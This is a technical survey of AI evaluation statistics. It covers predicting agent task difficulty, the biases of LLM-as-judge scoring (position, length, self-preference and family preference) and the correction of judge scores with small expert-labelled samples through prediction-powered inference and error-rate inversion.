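There is little direct evidence on using a prompted surrogate to choose which long agent runs to grade. The studies of active testing used single sentences or questions with short, checkable answers. The closest research is on predicting how difficult a task will be before any agent attempts it.

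In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade coding tasks on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge they require. A regression trained on past results then predicted each task's difficulty from the grades. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For new tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, the AUC was 0.743 when the regression was trained on other tasks from that benchmark and 0.696 when it was not. Using each agent's or model's average success rate instead gave 0.656 and 0.571 in the same two cases.

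The language model was also given each task's tests and reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 when the language model was given only the problem statement, so someone planning a benchmark who hasn't yet written the tests and solutions should expect less accurate predictions.

AUC can also make such predictions look better than they are. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) studied 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks and found that treating every task as equally difficult still gave an AUC of 0.715. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so the agents' abilities alone are enough to order many successes and failures correctly. Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well predictions ranked the tasks within a benchmark.

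Their best predictor was also a trained regression. Its inputs were the text of the task, a language model's reasoning about it, and five small models' uncertainty about each word of that reasoning. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the tasks' actual difficulty when it had been trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. The length of the task description alone gave a correlation of about 0.1. They estimate that these predictions use 25 times fewer tokens than running each task ten times. On a new benchmark, the predictions are too weak to replace those runs, but they could help a developer decide which tasks to try first.

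Faulty tests can make a surrogate's predictions wrong on agent tasks, much as wrong labels do on simple ones. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed. The audit found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor estimated that one task with missing information was about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. A large gap between predicted and actual difficulty might therefore help developers find faulty tasks, although Krsteski and Meyer checked this on only two examples.

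Agents' results are harder to predict because they also depend on the scaffold, the software and tools around the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used small sets of tasks to predict agents' results on eight full benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, the predicted scores became less accurate but the predicted ranking stayed reliable. Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70% of the time, which cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70%.

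A benchmark that ranks agents reliably may still rank the models inside them unreliably. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, CORE-Bench Hard scored 0.85 and OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, scored 0.15. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. A surrogate given only the model's name would miss these differences between scaffolds.

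Even a complete record of the run may not be enough for an accurate forecast. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models worked on long engineering tasks, then read the logs of their own runs and predicted their scores on hidden test cases. Each model was told in the prompt that the hidden cases differed from those available during development, and was asked to name the main risk. Every model still overestimated its score on average, by 13 to 40 points.

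## What happens to a result when the surrogate replaces the real grades

When a surrogate only chooses which items to label, its mistakes make the score less precise but do not bias it. If an evaluator instead uses the surrogate as a judge to grade every output and reports its average score as the result, its mistakes become part of that result. Fiedler describes this practice as common and says the results are often reported without any correction or confidence interval.

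### Where the bias comes from

The judge bias depends on three numbers. The true score b is the share of the target system's outputs that a trusted grader would accept. The other two are the judge's sensitivity p and specificity q. Bad outputs that the judge accepts raise the score, and good outputs that it rejects lower it:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

In the running example, the system is right on 1,600 of 2,000 items, so b is 0.80. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the right answers (p = 0.90) and rejects 70% of the wrong ones (q = 0.70). It then accepts 1,440 right answers and 120 wrong ones, or 1,560 in all. This gives the system a score of 78% instead of 80%, a bias of −2 points.

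The bias depends on the true score even if p and q stay fixed. This judge would overestimate a true score of 50% by ten points, match a true score of 75%, and underestimate a true score of 90% by six points.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

An evaluator would normally report a 95% confidence interval with the score. If the 2,000 items are a random sample of the tasks the evaluator cares about, the interval around the 78% score is 76.2–79.8%, which just excludes the true 80%. The usual formula accounts for random variation in which items are sampled, but not for the judge's bias. With 20,000 items, the interval would narrow to 77.4–78.6%, but the bias would still be −2 points.

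Adding items therefore makes the interval less likely to contain the true score. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, the interval would contain the true score about 92% of the time with 100 items, 81% with 500, 42% with 2,000 and almost never with 20,000.

The judge's estimate of 78% is still closer to the truth than an estimate from 100 expert grades would usually be. Its typical error, including the bias, is 2.2 points, compared with four points for the expert estimate, which would need about 330 grades to be as accurate. But the evaluator can't tell this from the judge's verdicts, which would look just as convincing if the bias were 12 points.

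### When the better system gets the lower score

A judge that is better than chance keeps systems in the right order if p, the share of right answers it accepts, and q, the share of wrong answers it rejects, are the same for every system. If either differs between systems, the order can change. Suppose a second system is right on 84% of the items, but the judge accepts only 85% of its right answers, perhaps because they are written in an unfamiliar style. With q still at 0.70, its score is 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.30, or 76.2%. It therefore ranks below the first system, which scored 78%, even though it is more accurate. This gap could be due to chance with 2,000 items, but it would look well established with 20,000.

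Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges read the reasoning that two small models had written for MMLU-Pro biology questions, with the final answer letter removed. The judges had to decide, without the answer key, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Score from Mistral Large | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
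| Score from Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 78.2% | −11.5 |

With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points, so the result looked conclusive but had the wrong sign. Mistral Large accepted about 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted most of the wrong answers from both. Checking with the other judge did not help because it made nearly the same mistake. That judge comes from the same family as Gemma, the model it underrated, so a preference for its own family cannot explain its mistake.

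A comparison can also come out right by luck, when the surrogate's errors on the two models happen to cancel. On law questions, the same two models had true accuracies of 33.4% and 30.8%, while Mistral Large estimated 72.3% and 69.8%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the estimated gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the errors did not cancel, and the weaker model appeared to be the better one.

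### Judging systems that are better than the judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can reverse the order of a whole group of systems. In their proof, the task is binary classification and the judge's answers serve as the answer key. Every system is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some items where the judge is wrong.

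Each such system agrees with the judge on all the items that the judge gets right. On the rest, a system that makes a mistake gives the same wrong answer as the judge, because there are only two options, and gets credit for it. A system that answers correctly is marked wrong. Its score is therefore:

proxy score = judge's accuracy + (1 − system's accuracy)

Suppose a judge's answers replace the answer key, the judge is right 80% of the time, and the systems being tested give a wrong answer only where the judge gives the same one. A system with 90% accuracy then scores 90%, one with 95% scores 85%, and a perfect system scores 80%, so the score falls as accuracy rises.

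Real systems do not fit this pattern exactly, and when a question has more than two options, a model and the judge can both be wrong but choose different answers. Dorner and colleagues therefore also used the four-option questions of MMLU. They created a series of fictitious, increasingly accurate models by correcting more and more of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. Scoring these models against GPT-4's answers heavily distorted their order, although GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions. Correcting a mistake raises a model's score if GPT-4 answered the question correctly and lowers it if GPT-4 made the same mistake.

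They then used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, to score the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The models' order changed a great deal, though it did not fully reverse. An evaluator who uses an older or cheaper model to grade new ones risks the same problem.

### How much protection agreement gives

Evaluators often justify a judge by how often it agrees with experts. For one system, this agreement is:

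r = b · p + (1 − b) · q

In the running example, r is 0.86, so the judge and the experts disagree on 14% of the answers. The bias is only −2 points because most of these disagreements cancel out. If they all went in one direction, the bias would be 14 points. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. An upward bias of that size is possible only if the true score is at most r, and a downward one only if it is at least 1 − r.

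When an evaluator compares two systems, the judge may score one too high and the other too low. Without further assumptions, the judge's ranking is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), where r is the judge's rate of agreement with experts on each system. Suppose the judge agrees with experts on 90% of each system's outputs, and the true scores are 70% and 85%. It could wrongly accept a tenth of the first system's answers and wrongly reject a tenth of the second's, which would reverse their order by changing the scores to 80% and 75%. If the true scores were two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both systems to guarantee the correct order.

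This is a worst case, and real errors usually cancel to some extent, but large biases still occur alongside high agreement. Thakur and colleagues report judges with over 90% agreement whose scores were more than ten points away from the human scores. The bias for one system cannot exceed the rate of disagreement on that system, so the 90% was presumably an average over several systems, with lower agreement on the ones with large biases.

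Reported agreement can also leave out the hardest cases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Agreement was around 85%, but Cohen's kappa was only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would only bring kappa down to nearly 0.8. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

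### Rare failures

Judge bias matters most when the evaluator is counting something rare, as in many safety tests. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe outputs and clears 97% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones. The judge is right on 97% of the outputs, but the reported failure rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and more than three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

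The reported rate also barely responds to improvements. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the judge would report 3.4%, and a system with no failures at all would still get 3.0%. A small difference in q can reverse a comparison. A system with a true failure rate of 1.5% would appear safer than the original, at 3.3%, if the judge cleared 98% of its safe outputs instead of 97%. This could happen, for example, if the system's refusals were shorter and gave the judge less text to flag.

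At a true failure rate of 1%, false alarms and missed failures would balance only if the judge cleared 99.9% of the safe outputs. The false-alarm rate is also hard to check, because an estimate of 3% from 200 safe outputs has a typical error of 1.2 points, which is more than the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure. A judge is more useful here for finding outputs that an expert should read. In this example, the expert would read 387 outputs instead of 10,000 and would miss ten unsafe ones.

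### Measured biases

A judge's bias distorts a comparison between systems when it affects them differently. A preference for the answer shown first need not favour any system if the evaluator randomises the order, but a preference for long answers favours any system that writes at length.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was still one of the most repeatable judges, giving almost the same verdicts each time.

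Showing a model each pair in both orders cancels its preference for one position, but scoring the pair as a tie when its choice changes also discards any real difference in quality. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four older open models changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and the paper scored these pairs as ties.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite pairs of answers so that the worse one had some irrelevant appeal, such as extra length or attractive formatting. To test the effect of position, the study put the worse answer first. The table gives the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after each change.

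| Judge | Accuracy before the changes | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 11% | 22% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 84% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 23% | 18% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80% | 13% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 41% | 22% | 46% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were equally accurate on the original pairs, but extra length misled o4-mini almost three times as often. Some of the changed verdicts are probably random, since judges also changed from wrong to right.

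Other studies disagree about how length affects verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, though the study used only one prompt and ordinary pairs of answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested answers with added filler. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the longer version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Because even the direction of the bias can vary, an evaluator has to test the particular judge and prompt.

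**Preference for its own outputs.** Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The difference was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other models gave them about 4.7.

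Hiding the names does little to prevent this. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them on 200 questions, the preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Longer answers may have deserved some of that gain, because completeness was one of the criteria. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own work but cannot yet show which of them is right.

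Clear criteria don't remove the preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular software tests, then ran the tests. They measured 1 − q, which is how often a judge passed a program that had failed. GPT-5's rate was 20 times as high for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the effect on the final score may have been small.

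On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than its general strictness would predict, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. Several other judges gave themselves about the expected score or slightly less. The reference grades came from a majority vote of five models, not from experts, so these figures are less certain than those for the software tests.

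**Preference for the same family.** In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no judge graded its own outputs, but judges still gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. That is larger than the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard. Familiarity may be part of the cause. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

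A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure. When Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favored their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better.

Judges' preferences for models from their own families do not always affect the result. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, graded the same systems with each of its three judges separately and with two ways of combining them. It found no strong sign that judges favoured their own families, and the comparison between systems stayed much the same.

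### When the judge's score is enough

An evaluator can use a judge's score without correction if the largest plausible bias would not change the decision. Suppose a buyer needs a system that is right at least 60% of the time, and the judge's score is 78%. If the judge agrees with experts on at least 90% of this system's outputs, the true score is at least 68%, apart from sampling error, and the buyer can go ahead. If the buyer needed 75%, the judge's score would not be enough to decide.

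According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge will rank systems in the right order, given enough items, if its bias for every system is smaller in size than half the smallest gap between true scores. In the running example the gap was four points, so the condition required both biases to be under two points in size. They were −2 and −7.8 points, so neither met it.

Very different systems are the easiest to rank. Thakur and colleagues tested nine systems, from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, and Mistral 7B ranked them almost as well as the word-matching grader did, with a correlation of 0.98. A judge may also be good enough for comparing two versions of one system during development, because their outputs are likely to be similar in style, so p and q should change little. This doesn't hold if the new version writes longer answers or formats them differently.

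A judge's uncorrected scores are a poor basis for publishing an exact accuracy, estimating the rate of a rare failure, or distinguishing systems that are a few points apart, especially if one of them is related to the judge. Using judges from several model families reduces the preference for their own outputs, but Pombal and colleagues found that some preference remains. For any of these uses, the evaluator needs some expert grades for each system, which can also correct the judge's score.

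## Correcting the surrogate with a small labelled sample

An evaluator who has a judge's verdict on every output and an expert's grade on some of them can estimate the judge's bias and remove it. In the running example, the judge accepted 78% of the outputs, while the true score is 80%. Suppose experts grade a random 100 of the 2,000 outputs. One correction estimates the judge's error rates from these grades and uses them to estimate the true score from the judge's score. The other, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the average gap between the experts' and the judge's grades on the 100 outputs and shifts the judge's overall score by that amount.

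### Inverting the error rates

With sensitivity p, specificity q and a true score of b, the judge's raw score is s = p·b + (1 − q)(1 − b). Solving this for b gives:

b = (s + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.90 and q = 0.70, the corrected score is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, which is the true score. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

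The evaluator has to estimate p and q from the graded outputs. Only about 20 of the 100 are wrong, so the estimate of q is rough. On average the judge rejects 14 of these 20. The corrected score is 76% if it happens to reject 12, and 83% if it rejects 16.

The denominator, p + q − 1, is Youden's J, the factor by which the judge shrinks differences in true accuracy. A judge with p = 0.60 and q = 0.50 has a J of only 0.1, so a ten-point difference in true accuracy changes its score by one point. Dividing by J then multiplies the raw score's sampling error by ten. When p + q equals 1, the raw score is the same whatever the true accuracy, and the formula divides by zero.

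Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for all three estimated quantities. Its width depends on the variance of the corrected score, which is approximately:

Var = [ s(1 − s)/N + (1 − b)² · q(1 − q)/n₀ + b² · p(1 − p)/n₁ ] / (p + q − 1)²

N is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, here 1,900, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of expert-graded outputs that were wrong and right. In the running example, the 95% interval is ±11.5 points. The 100 expert grades alone would give ±7.8, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to correct it this way.

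Lee and colleagues worked out when inversion is more precise than the expert grades alone, assuming a judge with equal p and q and an unlimited supply of outputs. Both rates must exceed about 0.85 when the true score is 50%, the most favourable case, and about 0.89 when it is 80%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

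The width of the interval also depends on how the labelled sample is split between right and wrong answers. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the sample in the running example would have about 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which narrows the interval to ±11.3 points, compared with ±12.3 for an even split. An evaluator can choose the split only by drawing from answers that experts have already graded, since nobody knows which new answers are wrong until an expert has read them.

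Inversion works well when J is high and sensitivity and specificity are both estimated from many labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, correction barely changes a raw match rate of 20% but lowers one of 5% to about 2%, because most of the matches in the 5% are false positives. The paper reports both raw and corrected figures.

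With too few labels, the formula can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected defect rate was zero or less because there was no signal to correct.

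### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023. It needs no estimate of p or q:

b̂ = s_rest + (y_lab − s_lab)

Here s_rest is the judge's average score on the outputs without expert grades, and y_lab and s_lab are the experts' and the judge's averages on the labelled sample. Suppose the experts accept 83 of the 100 labelled outputs and the judge accepts 80. The judge's average is three points too low on this sample, so we add three points to its 78% on the other 1,900 outputs and get 81%. If the labelled outputs are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

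A bad judge does make the estimate vary more, possibly more than the labels alone. The tuned version, usually called PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

b̂ = y_lab + λ · (s_rest − s_lab)

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the experts' average. The best weight is:

λ = N/(N + n) · Cov(y, s)/Var(s)

n is the number of labels, Cov(y, s) is the covariance between the experts' and the judge's grades, and Var(s) is the variance of the judge's grades. In the running example, an answer that the judge accepts is right 92% of the time and one that it rejects is right 36% of the time. The difference, 0.56, is the covariance divided by the variance, and multiplying by 1,900/2,000 gives a λ of 0.53. The judge accepted two points more of the labelled outputs than of the rest, which suggests that the labelled ones were slightly better than average. The tuned estimate therefore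 moves the experts' 83% down by about one point, to 82%.

As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from the labels alone. The table gives the 95% interval, in points either side of the estimate, for three judges grading the same system with 100 labels.

| Method | Weak judge (p = 0.80, q = 0.50) | Running example (p = 0.90, q = 0.70) | Strong judge (p = 0.97, q = 0.90) |
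|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Inversion | 28.3 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| Plain PPI | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 7.6 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

This order holds in general. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples plain PPI has a lower variance than inversion unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI does at least as well as plain PPI and matches maximum likelihood, which fits the true score and both error rates together. For right-or-wrong grades, no other standard method has a lower variance than these two with the same data.

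In this example, the judge's uncorrected score of 78% has a typical error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.3 for tuned PPI. The evaluator accepts the larger error to get an interval that remains valid when the judge's bias is much larger than two points.

### How many labels the judge can save

The sample efficiency factor is the variance of the estimate from labels alone divided by the variance of the estimate that also uses the judge. A factor of 1.5 means that 100 labels do the work of 150. Dorner and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed:

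1 / (1 − ρ²)

The judge's grades account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true grades, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With unlimited judged outputs, the evaluator can remove all the sampling error from that share, but only expert grades can reduce the error from the rest. This limit applies to every unbiased method that treats the grades as right or wrong, relies on a random sample of labels and uses no other information about the outputs.

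In the running example, ρ² is 0.34, so the limit is about 1.5. With 1,900 outputs that only the judge graded, the factor is 1.47, and the interval narrows from ±7.8 to ±6.5 points. At GDPval's $86 per expert grade, the 47 labels saved would cost about $4,000, far more than the cost of 2,000 verdicts from a prompted judge.

Having the model judge more outputs soon stops improving the estimate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied PPI to a shopping search engine, measuring the share of relevant products among the first four results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries lowered it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own, and cost $946. Judging only 3,000 queries gave almost the same result and would have cost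 about $47 at the same price per query.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers systems at least as good as their judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two.

Agreement counts the right answers that the judge accepts plus the wrong answers that it rejects. The target's score counts all the right answers, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. If agreement is no higher than the score, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. At most half of the rejected answers are then wrong, which limits how much we can learn from the verdict.

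For example, suppose a system gets 200 of 2,000 items wrong, and the judge rejects all of them along with 200 right answers. The judge's agreement and the system's score are both 90%. Although the judge misses no mistakes, ρ² is only 0.44 and the factor is at most 1.8. If mistakes are rarer and the judge still rejects as many right answers as wrong ones, the factor gets closer to two but never exceeds it.

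The theorem matters most for new frontier systems, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The running example is more favourable because the judge's agreement (86%) is higher than the system's score (80%), but the surrogate still reduces the number of labels needed by much less than half.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor from the correlations measured in their experiments. On MMLU it was below two, often far below, except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. They also note that earlier studies of PPI rarely found that it raised the effective sample size by more than 50%, and never by 100%.

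A judge that gives probabilities can do somewhat better than one that only accepts or rejects. Dorner and colleagues scored each MMLU answer by the probability Llama 3.1 405B gave it, and this raised the factor in every comparison. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge. They proved that PPI with such scores has the same limit of two, provided the judge's probabilities, once recalibrated, agree with the truth no more often than the target is right.

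A judge can agree with the correct labels most of the time without reducing the number of labels an evaluator needs. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its outputs at random, the judge's verdicts match the correct labels on 90.5% of the outputs. The judge has no bias, but its verdicts are unrelated to quality, so ρ² is zero. The evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero, and would need as many labels to establish that as to measure the system's score directly.

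Larger savings are possible when the judge is better at grading than the target is at the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the target, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to a factor of four. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than finding it, when there is enough data to train a specialised grader, or when the target is a cheap, weaker model.

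The evaluator can also sample outputs for labelling unevenly instead of uniformly at random. One way is to sort outputs into groups, for example by the judge's confidence, and apply PPI within each group. The limit set by ρ² still holds inside each group, and Dorner and colleagues found that for frontier models, PPI within groups seldom reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups. The theorem also does not cover active testing, because active testing does not sample uniformly.

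### Coverage with few labels

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 outputs, 20 to 200 labels and judges that were right 60 to 80% of the time. All the corrected 90% intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time or more. Tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than plain PPI's, while inversion's were 3 to 15 times as wide as tuned PPI's. With only 20 labels, inversion also gave noticeably biased estimates.

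The next experiment used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Between 41 and 49 votes per comparison served as labels. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with inversion. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

However, the votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, which corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.02 to 0.22, so the judges seem to have saved no labels. Tuned PPI kept the weak judges from doing much harm.

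Tuned PPI is, in theory, never less precise than the labels alone, but the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and a poor estimate can make the result worse. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software package that reduces this problem by pulling the estimate of λ towards a more stable value and accounting for its uncertainty. The package gives no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system.

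Arawjo's simulations also suggest when a judge is worth using. With a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge made the labelled sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. At 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, which hardly justifies the extra work. For right-or-wrong grades, these ρ² values correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6 and 0.43.

Higher agreement doesn't make it safe to skip the correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and counted how often the uncorrected grades showed a significant difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when a standard measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. The likely reason is that a judge with little random error but a consistent bias makes a false difference look very certain. For right-or-wrong grades, higher agreement, measured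 by kappa, did lower the risk, but even at a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate could reach about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

In one of Arawjo's synthetic examples, a judge that favoured long texts scored two versions of a program that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The new version was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it wrote shorter texts, and the judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. PPI with 15 labelled items per version changed the estimate to +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, without anyone having to identify the judge's bias towards long texts.

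If the judge and the experts agree on all 30 labelled outputs, PPI treats the judge as perfect, even though a judge that disagrees with experts on nearly 10% of outputs would match them on all 30 one time in 20. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to each system's labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects.

### Reusing labels for another system

Unlike PPI, inversion can use labels from a different system, as long as the judge's p and q stay the same. Suppose the evaluator has labels only for an older system that was right 60% of the time. With p and q from the running example, the judge would have overestimated that system's score by six points. PPI would subtract those six points from the new system's 78% and report 72%. Inversion would still give the correct 80%, because it does not require the two systems to have the same true score.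 Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true scores differed but the judge's error rates did not.

Fiedler tested whether real error rates are that stable, using the biology questions on which Mistral Large had wrongly put Gemma 3 12B behind Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge had Gemma 12.7 points behind, when it was actually 4.8 points ahead. Inversion with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). Inversion divides any mismatch between the assumed and true error rates by J, and the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09.

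Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned PPI with separate labels got the direction right, but its estimate of +15 points was too high, and its interval of +6 to +24 narrowly excluded the true gap. The study used one split between labelled and unlabelled questions, so an unlucky split may explain the error.

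Checking J for each system catches some of these failures. On biology questions, the two models' J values clearly differed. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, but shared inversion with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind a model that was practically its equal, with an interval that excluded zero. Tuned PPI estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. Evaluators who compare systems should therefore collect labels for each one, although this removes most of inversion's advantage.

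### What better knowledge of the judge would be worth

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derived the sample efficiency factor for an evaluator who knows p and q exactly:

1 + (N/n) · ρ²

In the running example this factor is 7.4, so 100 labels would give the same precision as about 740 without the judge, and the interval would shrink to ±2.9 points. The factor-two limit does not apply here, because it holds only when the evaluator has to learn about the judge from the labels. Unlike the limit for PPI, this factor keeps growing as the judge grades more outputs.

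A wrong assumption about the error rates causes a bias that more data cannot remove. If the evaluator in the running example assumed that p was 0.95 instead of 0.90, inversion would give 74% instead of 80%. An error of the same size in q would matter less, because the system gives far fewer wrong answers than right ones.

Shen and colleagues propose a compromise that fits the true score and the error rates together but keeps each error rate within a plausible range estimated from the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. A version that also sorted outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels, where a small bias matters less than a large variance. The method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to compute the estimate, so it adds no outside knowledge of the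 judge, and the theory does not cover this double use.

The same problem arises when a regulator or buyer has to decide whether a system meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) translates the permitted failure rate into a rejection rate for the judge, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a buyer will accept a failure rate below 25%. At a true failure rate of 25%, the judge in the running example would also reject 25% of outputs. With 100 labels the margin is about six points, so the system passes only if the judge rejects fewer than 19%. The judge rejects 22%, so the buyer cannot approve the system, even though its true failure rate of 20% meets the standard.

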